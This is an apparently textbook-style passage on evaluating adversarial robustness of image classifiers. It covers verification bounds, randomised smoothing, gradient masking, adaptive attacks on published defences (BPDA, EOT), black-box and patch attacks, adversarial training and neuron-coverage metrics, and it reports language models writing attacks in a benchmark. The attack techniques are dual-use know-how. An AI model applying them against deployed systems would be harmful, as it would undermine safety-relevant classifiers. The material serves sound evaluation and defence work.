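The distance an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that alters the label, so DeepFool's 0.049 on the second clean image doesn't rule out an error at 0.044 or less. More computation can lower an attack's best distance but never raise it.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when comparing two networks. They give the established network the full 12,000 passes per image and the new one only 4,000. If the new network's robustness curve is already below the established network's, they reject the new network, since further attacks could only lower its curve. This shows how the two networks would compare after the full test, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust. Both curves are only upper limits, and a better attack might lower the established network's curve by more.

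### Exact answers

To find the true minimum, a tester has to rule out every smaller perturbation, which verification methods do with a proof. We can try this on the four-pixel network with the second clean image, measuring perturbations in the L-infinity norm. PGD found an error within a budget of 0.03, so we might ask whether there is one within 0.024.

Within this budget, h1 and h2 stay on and h3 stays off. Only h4 is undecided, because the sum inside it can lie anywhere between −0.038 and 0.058. We can therefore split the problem into two linear problems, one with h4 off, where x3 can exceed x4 by at most 0.5, and one with h4 on. The lowest possible margin is 0.006 in both cases, so no error exists within 0.024. At a budget of 0.025, the lowest margin is exactly zero, reached at (0.375, 0.425, 0.725, 0.225), so the minimum distance is 0.025.

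Mixed-integer programming automates this splitting. It gives each undecided neuron an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and adds inequalities that tie the neuron's output to its input. Writing s for the sum inside h4, the inequalities in our example are:

- h4 ≥ 0 and h4 ≥ s;
- h4 ≤ 0.058a;
- h4 ≤ s + 0.038(1 − a).

If a is 0, these constraints force h4 to be 0, and if a is 1, they force it to equal s. A general-purpose solver then looks for the lowest margin over all pixels and all values of a. It can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number it must examine doubles with each undecided neuron.

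Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input. It corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail. Its main tests were on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each.

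An exact solver can also check how good an attack is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex in 2017 to compute provably minimal adversarial examples for a small MNIST network. They found that adversarial training had increased the true distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 4.2. No attack could have established this, because the distance an attack finds can also grow when the attack becomes less effective.

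Huang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verification methods either handled only small networks or relied on approximation. Later solvers can handle larger networks, but every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case. Running time also depends on the perturbation budget, since a larger budget leaves more neurons undecided.

### Lower limits that are cheaper to prove

A tester may not need the exact minimum. Proving that no error exists within some distance can be enough, even if the true minimum is larger. The simplest method for proving this, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take and passes those ranges on to the next layer.

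On the second clean image with an L-infinity budget of ε, h1 is at least 1.25 − 3ε and h2 is at most 1.11 + 3ε. For budgets between 0.005 and 0.27, h3 is zero and h4 may be zero. The margin is therefore at least 0.14 − 6ε, which is positive for every budget below 0.0233, so there is no error within that distance. The smallest change that causes an error is 0.025. The bound is lower because it assumes the worst value for each neuron separately. Maximizing h2 requires raising x3, but h4 stays at zero only if x3 doesn't rise too far.

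A linear bound can take account of this conflict. ReLU(s) is always at least s/4, whether s is positive or negative, so we can replace h4 with a quarter of the sum inside it. While h3 is zero, this gives

margin ≥ 2x1 + x2 − 3x4 − 0.5

The right-hand side is 0.15 at the clean image, and a budget of ε can lower it by at most 6ε, so it stays positive until ε reaches 0.025, the exact answer. The fraction ¼ happens to be the best choice here. Zero gives 0.0233 again, and one gives only 0.015. In a deep network, a program has to choose such a fraction for every undecided neuron, and the errors from one layer widen the ranges in the next. The lower limit can therefore be far below the true minimum, even when no misclassified image is nearby.

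A tester can bracket robust accuracy by combining a proof with an attack. If a bound proves that 60% of test images keep their correct labels under any change within a budget, and the best attack leaves 66% correct, robust accuracy is between 60% and 66%. For the other 6% of images, neither method has settled whether a change within the budget can alter the label.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the neurons. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each copy and returns the label that the network gives most often. This vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it instead of the original network. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

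σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

If we add noise with σ = 0.05 to the first clean image, the four-pixel network answers A about 77.6% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.776) is 0.759, so the guaranteed distance is 0.05 × 0.759 ≈ 0.038. This matches the L2 distance in the first table because the network is almost linear over the range of the noise. A tester has to estimate the probability by sampling. If the network labelled 776 of 1,000 noisy copies A, a cautious estimate at 99.9% confidence would be about 73%, and the guaranteed distance would fall to about 0.031. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this is a statistical guarantee, because there is a small, known chance that the sample was misleading.

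Smoothing only requires running the network many times, so it works for networks far too large for exact solvers. Researchers had applied it to ImageNet classifiers by 2019. If the network cannot recognise noisy images, the vote will often give the wrong label. More noise can increase the guaranteed distance for images the network still recognises, but the network then recognises fewer images.

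## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

When an attack finds no errors, either the network is robust or the attack searched badly, and the robust accuracy figure would be the same in both cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Certified bounds can show this for some images. For the rest, testers have only attacks, so they have to test the attack as well as the network.

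### How a network can hide its gradient

Suppose someone tries to defend the four-pixel network by rounding its margin to the nearest 0.001. At the first clean image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44), the margin is 0.12, and it stays at 0.12 when any pixel changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0, 0), and FGSM returns the clean image unchanged, however large the budget. A tester would record the image as robust. But rounding has only removed the gradient that FGSM needs. The network still gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47) a margin of −0.06 and mislabels it B.

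The tester can recover the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the margin. Raising x1 by 0.01 takes the margin from 0.12 to 0.14, a rate of 2. Doing the same for the other pixels gives (2, 1, −1, −2), the gradient of the undefended network, and the attack works again. Each change has to be large enough to affect the margin despite the rounding, since raising x1 by only 0.0001 would leave the margin at 0.12.

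PGD would occasionally succeed even without a gradient, because it starts from a random point, and the classifier labels about one in 96 random points within the budget of 0.03 as B. In an image with thousands of pixels, random changes mostly cancel out, so a random start succeeds much less often.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence makes masking inevitable, and describe three causes:

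- Rounding, other sudden jumps or numerical errors make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong.
- Random parts make the gradient different on every run.
- Very long chains of computation make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six under the original papers' attacks and under the new ones.

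| Defence | What it does to the image | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image, or rebuilds it from pieces of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
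| PixelDefend | Uses a generative model to make it more typical | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding works much like the rounding example. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed to get its answer, but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. They called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradients point in a useful direction, but they are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

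For defences with random parts, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT brought the accuracy of the network defended by random resizing to zero, even when they counted an image as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten. The paper on random resizing had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible.

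Athalye and colleagues partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Their attack worked on 45% of the digits. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its original paper had reported.

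### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Almost no papers on defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the newer defences were therefore more reliable. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and circumvented them all using techniques that were already well known. They concluded that the original tests had not established robustness, but not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

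One defence, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the margin changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a version combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which showed that the combined version was less robust than adversarial training alone.

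Another defence added noise to an image and measured how much the logits changed to detect adversarial examples. It caught 71.4% of attacks in its own paper. It could detect minimum-norm attacks because their images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the label, and PGD because it made the network unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed their attack to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images.

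Masking can also be accidental. One of the thirteen defences took the exponential of a number and then its logarithm. This should return the original number, but it made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these two operations was enough to break the defence.

### Handing the work to language models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. Two of them later helped test how much of this work language models could do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language model received a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to write an attack. The attack succeeded if accuracy fell below half of its value on unaltered images.

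Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in the benchmark's first version, got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. The model never found a remedy when gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

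The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives higher figures. The best combination of models broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A tester could already use such a model to look for easy breaks, at roughly $0.50 to $4 per defence in the first version's tests. But the model may fail because of an old library, so its failure is very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

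### Warning signs in the results

A tester can often detect masking without understanding the defence. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly:

- **One step beats many.** An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more.
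- **An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.** With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole image.
- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.** Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

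The original tests of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. With adversarial training added, the network kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

These signs are good reasons to distrust a result, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises a trend of treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. The noise-based detector's own paper showed no clear warning signs, partly because it reported so little beyond detection rates.

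Randomness in a network's answers can look like gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues tried thousands of random perturbations on a defence built from generative models, its MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. But the network's answers varied so much that it mislabelled even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the network made a mistake. A tester should therefore run each clean image several times before interpreting the results of random search on a network with random parts.

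### Attacks that need no gradient

Attacks that don't use the target network's gradient are a useful second check because gradient masking cannot make them fail in the same way. The one that needs the least computation is a transfer attack, which tries adversarial examples made for a substitute network on the target, on the assumption that both may have learned the same fragile features. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. They can therefore rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, such as the one for k-winners-take-all, whose original evaluation used transfer as its black-box test.

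The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, queries the target directly and needs only its labels. It starts from an image that the network mislabels and moves towards the clean image while keeping the label wrong. On the rounded four-pixel network, it can start from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which is labelled B. A binary search between this image and the clean one finds the boundary near x4 = 0.5, at an L2 distance of 0.06 from the clean image. From there, the attack tries random sideways moves combined with small moves towards the clean image, and keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. One such move might reach (0.475, 0.49, 0.51, 0.47), which is still labelled B but is 0.042 from the clean image. The smallest distance that changes the label is 0.038.

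This blind search needs about a million queries per ImageNet photograph. HopSkipJump, a successor from 2019, makes many small random changes to an image at the boundary and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class. This reduces the queries to thousands or tens of thousands.

Square Attack, also from 2019, uses the network's scores as well as its labels. Its L-infinity version picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel in it up or down by the whole budget, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

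| Attack | Information from the target | Typical queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None while making the image | 1, to check the result | Usually less than half of images |
| Boundary Attack | Label | About a million on ImageNet | Always has a wrong label, but may need a large change |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Thousands to tens of thousands | As above, but reaches short distances sooner |
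| Square Attack | Scores | Under 200 on average for undefended ImageNet networks at a budget of 0.05 | Over 99% on those networks within 10,000 queries |

Robust networks take far more queries to fool. Square Attack is the most important part of AutoAttack for a tester who suspects gradient masking, because it doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations of minimum-norm attacks cannot reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients, because all of those attacks use them.

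The k-winners-take-all paper used only 20 to 40 steps for some of its attacks, and stopping a black-box attack early can be just as misleading. Tramèr and colleagues say that attacks using only labels can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. A tester short of time can run a label-only attack on a few hundred images and compare its results with the white-box attack's, image by image. If it finds an error within the perturbation budget where the white-box attack found none, the white-box attack needs fixing.

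### Beyond one image and one file

The attacks so far make a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels a network gives to many images. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one by going through a set of photographs. Whenever the current pattern did not change a photograph's label, they used DeepFool to find the extra change needed and added it to the pattern. They let no pixel value change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs. A tester can use the method to find out whether a network has a general weakness or many unrelated ones, but if the method fails, individual images could still be vulnerable to their own perturbations.

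Printed patches test whether an attack still works when seen through a camera. The attacker may change a small area by any amount, so the patch is visible and no small L-infinity budget applies. The attacker averages the gradient over random positions, sizes and lighting, as EOT does for random defences, so that the patch works from different distances and angles. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when the sticker lay beside the banana. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier mislabelled it in about 85% of the video frames they took from a moving car. These results concern particular classifiers and scenes, so a tester has to repeat the test with the camera and conditions planned for the network.

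### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence to have survived repeated re-evaluation. Mądry and colleagues stated its aim as a problem with two levels:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss within the budget

An inner search makes the loss as high as possible by changing the image, and the outer one lowers it by changing the weights. In practice, each round of training has three steps:

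1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.

The attack has to be repeated throughout training because each change to the weights can create new errors. It also has to be strong. Cascade adversarial training, one of the nine ICLR defences, trained its final network on single-step attacks and stored examples from an earlier network. The final network kept about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015, while the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding also failed because its training attack was too weak to find the errors that BPDA later found.

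Athalye and colleagues believed that the method of Mądry and colleagues does not mask gradients. Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs, and the attacks by Athalye and colleagues succeeded on many images but did not lower accuracy below the reported figure. When a robust model is tested, strong attacks find errors, different attacks give similar accuracy, and accuracy falls steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grows.

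Adversarial training with the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training, because each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a robust network may also have to be much larger, which would increase the difference in computation further. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor scaling with network size among the method's main limitations, along with lower accuracy on unaltered images and weak protection against kinds of image change not used in training.

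In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% for the same network design. Later networks have narrowed the gap. A copy of the RobustBench ranking from about 2024, included in Carlini's data-extraction exercise *Initial Query*, lists a leading network with 93.27% clean accuracy. That network was trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, so the gap narrowed partly through the use of more data and computation. Clean accuracy also depends on the design of the network. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, warns that comparing robust networks with the top ordinary ones does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the designs differ.

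### How robust the best networks are

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each. At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, the two best CIFAR-10 networks kept 67.8% accuracy. The best ImageNet network kept 53.9% at 4/255. With 1,000 images, chance could move these figures by about three percentage points either way. The team's own largest combination of attacks gave almost the same results (67.8% to 67.9% on the two CIFAR-10 networks and 54.1% on the ImageNet one), so neither set seems to have missed many errors that the other found.

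These are the best networks in that selection, not the best ever published. The top network in Carlini's copy of the RobustBench ranking had 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *MeanSparse*, a paper from later in 2024, reported 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same budgets. Its method suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations. That could also flatten gradients, so an independent adaptive attack would be particularly useful before anyone treats the gain as real.

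To limit the problem, RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and records the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

The figures also hold only for the stated norm. The two best CIFAR-10 networks kept about 71% accuracy at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Their accuracy fell to about 10% when Scionis and colleagues instead used an L1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The best ImageNet network's accuracy dropped from about 54% to 15.5% under an L2 budget of 3.

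## Measuring which parts of a network the tests exercise

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much of a network the test images exercise. Code coverage can't measure it either, because every image runs the same code. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, not in that code.

Pei and colleagues measured both code coverage and neuron coverage in fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. For every network, ten randomly chosen test inputs ran every line of the Python code but brought at most 33.1% of the neurons above an output of 0.75. In ResNet50, a photograph classifier with 94,059 neurons by their count, the share was 0.3%.

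This rules out code coverage, but a measure that varies between test suites is not necessarily useful. Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that neuron activity reflects what an image shows. In LeNet-5, an MNIST network with 268 neurons by their count, a digit activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared an average of 45.9. Two images therefore activate about 121 neurons in total if they show different digits but only about 94 if they show the same one, so variety raises the score, at least in a very small suite.

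### Counting active neurons

A test suite covers a neuron if the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one image in the suite. Neuron coverage is then

(number of neurons the suite covers) / (number of neurons in the network)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* instead counts the neurons whose activation exceeds t for all images in the suite, so an extra test could never raise coverage and might lower it. Adding an all-black image would reduce the four-pixel network's coverage to zero, because that image leaves all four hidden neurons at zero. The formula is evidently a slip, since the description of the experiments says "at least one input". *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the error, so a tester should not implement the formula as printed in either paper.

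In the four-pixel network, the first clean image covers two of the four hidden neurons, h1 and h2, at a threshold of 0, and only h1 at a threshold of 1.4. The table adds two more images, one at a time.

| Image added | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Total coverage at t = 0 | Total coverage at t = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44) | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.71, 0.20) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.01 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
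| (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Activations may be much larger in one layer of a real network than in another, so a single threshold would treat the layers unequally. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the activations where the ranges differ. For each image, they subtract the layer's lowest output from every output in the layer, then divide by the difference between the highest and lowest outputs. The first image's activations become 1, 0.92, 0 and 0, and the third image's become 1, 0.45, 0.1 and 0.

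Rescaling makes the threshold relative to the other activations in the layer. The most active neuron in a layer always scores 1, so every image covers at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1. A single very large activation also pushes the other scores in its layer towards zero. For example, the third image does not cover h2 at a threshold of 0.5, although h2's activation before rescaling is 0.9. In a layer without ReLU, the lowest output can be negative, in which case a neuron with an output of zero scores above 0 and counts as active even at a threshold of 0.

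A tester also has to decide what counts as one neuron. In a convolutional layer, each filter (one set of shared weights) has a separate activation at every position in the image. Pei and colleagues counted 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small convolutional network, so they seem to have treated each filter as one neuron. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 15,230 in an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, which suggests they counted each position separately.

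### How far the threshold decides the result

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage on eight networks with suites of 100 unaltered images, balanced across the classes, before using those images for attacks. The table shows the average and the results for two of the networks. FCNet5 is a fully connected network for MNIST, and DenseNet121 is a much larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

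| Threshold | Average of eight networks | FCNet5 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.61% | 96.09% | 96.46% |
| 0.2 | 22.79% | 61.21% | 12.88% |
| 0.5 | 4.78% | 15.01% | 1.20% |
| 0.75 | 1.20% | 4.33% | 0.16% |

The threshold even changes how the networks rank by coverage. DenseNet121 has the highest coverage of the eight at a threshold of 0 and the lowest at 0.75. Nobody has a principled reason for preferring one of these values. At 0, a better test suite could score only a little higher, and at 0.75 the score leaves out most of the network's activity.

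The effect of the threshold also depends on the number of images. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through ResNet20, another convolutional classifier. Coverage was 100% at thresholds of 0 and 0.2, 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75. With so many images, raising the threshold barely lowered coverage until it passed 0.5.

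Two laboratories can report very different coverage figures for the same threshold, test set and network design. For LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.75, the full MNIST test set covered 57.7% of neurons according to Pei and colleagues and 23.81% according to Usman and colleagues. The lower figure fits 10 neurons out of 42, whereas Pei and colleagues counted 52 neurons in total, so Usman and colleagues probably left out the ten output neurons. This explains only part of the gap, because removing ten covered output neurons from the higher figure lowers it from 30 of 52 to 20 of 42, or 47.6%. The two groups also trained their networks separately, to accuracies of 98.33% and 90.6%.

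### Dividing up each neuron's range

Neuron coverage treats activations of 0.01 and 2 alike if both exceed the threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed criteria that distinguish between them. They run the training images through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They call the range between these limits the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. A full record of how often each output occurs would be more informative but would take too much computation for a large network.

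Suppose that h1 and h2 ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and h3 and h4 from 0 to 0.1. The table gives the score of the same three images under each criterion.

| Criterion | What it counts | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold for at least one image | t = 0 | 4 of 4 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of the training ranges that contain at least one activation, with k equal sections per neuron | k = 5 | 6 of 20 |
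| Boundary coverage | Upper and lower training limits that at least one activation passes | Limits from training images | 1 of 8 |
| Strong-activation coverage | Upper training limits that at least one activation passes | Limits from training images | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image | k = 1 | 1 of 4 |

The three activations of h1 fall into two of its five sections, and so do those of h2. h3 and h4 each cover only their lowest section. The third image raises h3 to 0.2, above its training maximum of 0.1, and this is the only case that boundary and strong-activation coverage count. Top-k coverage needs no training images. With k = 1 it counts only h1, the most active neuron for all three images, and with k = 2 it would also count h2.

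Multisection coverage doesn't help compare single images because, as *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out, almost every image gets the same score. An image gives each neuron one activation, which falls into one of that neuron's k sections, so the score is 1/k unless some activations lie outside the training range. For the same reason, a suite needs at least 1,000 images to reach 100% when k is 1,000. On the full MNIST test set, Usman and colleagues measured 90.7% for LeNet-5 with ten sections and 59.10% with 1,000.

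The same test set scored much lower on the boundary criteria, reaching 1.16% strong-activation coverage and 0.58% boundary coverage on LeNet-5. Usman and colleagues conclude that the test images are distributed very much like the training images. ReLU also restricts boundary coverage, because a ReLU neuron whose lowest training output is zero can never go lower. If every neuron is like this, no input can pass the lower limits, which make up half of the total, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

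All the criteria that use training ranges are sensitive to outliers. One unusual training image can stretch a neuron's range, leaving sections that ordinary tests never reach and an upper limit that hardly any image exceeds. Ma and colleagues use the lowest and highest outputs without adjusting for outliers, so the choice of training images is another setting that affects measured coverage.

Papers also sometimes use the same name for different rules. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, count a neuron towards multisection coverage only if the suite reaches all of its sections. By that rule, the three images above score 0 of 4 instead of 6 of 20. Their version of boundary coverage uses only upper limits, which makes it the same as strong-activation coverage.

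### Testing connections between layers

All the criteria so far apply to neurons one at a time, so they don't measure how a neuron affects the next layer. Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage, from aviation software. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if a car is moving and its door is open. The rule requires a pair of tests that differ only in whether the door is open, with the alarm sounding in one but not the other, and a similar pair that differ only in whether the car is moving.

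In the neural version, a neuron in one layer takes the place of the condition, and a neuron in the next layer takes the place of the decision. A suite covers this pair of neurons if it contains two images that produce the required changes:

| Criterion | Change in the earlier layer | Change in the chosen neuron of the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron switches on or off | It switches on or off |
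| Value-sign | The chosen neuron's value changes substantially, and no neuron switches | It switches on or off |
| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron switches on or off | Its value changes substantially without switching |
| Value-value | The chosen neuron's value changes substantially, and no neuron switches | Its value changes substantially without switching |

The tester decides what "substantially" means. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no minimum change for the earlier neuron and admit that these choices are experimental.

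In the four-pixel network, we can treat the margin as the neuron in the later layer. The image (0.8, 0.35, 0.6, 0.6) leaves h3 off and has a margin of 0.15. Changing the image to (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6) switches h3 on, leaves every other hidden neuron in the same on/off state, and lowers the margin to −0.1. These two images give sign-sign coverage of h3 and the margin. Here h3 causes the margin's change of sign, because without h3 the second image's margin would be 0.3.

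An example in the paper by Sun and colleagues shows that sign-sign coverage does not always isolate a cause in this way. Between two inputs, one neuron falls from 0.4 to zero, and the sum inside a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14. The pair of neurons counts as covered because no other neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off. But one of them rises from 0 to 2, which does not count as a switch because the rule treats a sum of exactly zero as on. That neuron's connection has a weight of −7, so it accounts for the whole −14. If only the chosen neuron had changed, the sum would have fallen to zero and the later neuron would still have counted as on. A covered pair therefore shows only that the two changes happened together, although Sun and colleagues present their criteria as capturing causal relations.

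These criteria are much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues prove that a suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage in its simplest on-off form, since a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two images, but the reverse does not hold. Usman and colleagues found that the MNIST test set reached 96.12% neuron coverage on LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0 but only 10.62% sign-sign coverage. They treated groups of neurons as units to keep the calculation manageable.

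The number of pairs also grows quickly. A network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 152 hidden neurons but 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs. Sun and colleagues got similar coverage when they kept only the ten largest weights into each neuron. This reduces the computation needed to test a small network, but a tester should report the restriction because it changes which pairs count.

### Comparing whole layers

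Surprise adequacy measures how much an image's activations in one or more chosen layers differ from those of the training images. One version estimates how likely the activations are, given the training data, and others measure a distance. Each image gets a score, which has no upper limit. To compute surprise coverage, a tester chooses a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into equal buckets and finds the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. If the bounds are 0 and 2 and there are ten buckets, three images with scores of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.9 fill two buckets, for a coverage of 20%. The tester also chooses the layers, the measure of difference and the number of buckets.

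Neuron path coverage is based on how a decision passes through the network. According to *Themis* (2024), a paper on a testing system for neural networks, it aims to provide an interpretable criterion that describes a model's decision logic. It is comparable to control flow in ordinary software, the order in which a program's statements run, whereas neuron coverage is closer to counting the statements that run.

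Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no thresholds or sections. They argued that a criterion should describe continuous outputs, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings. For each layer, NLC builds a table of the variance of each neuron's activation over the test suite and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how much their activations rise and fall together. The layer's score is the average absolute value of the table's entries, and the network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

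For the first two images in the four-pixel network, the score is about 0.0044. That number means little by itself, because there is no maximum to compare it with.

### Why a coverage score should not fall when tests are added

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. They say a coverage score must be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it. Suppose two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

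Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by updating the score only when new images raise it. The result then depends on the order of the images. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100, because adding +5 and −5 would lower it. Kim and colleagues tested the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. For VGG16, an older image classifier, the lowest score on ImageNet was 10.42% below the highest. The smallest difference was 0.84%, for another network on CIFAR-10.

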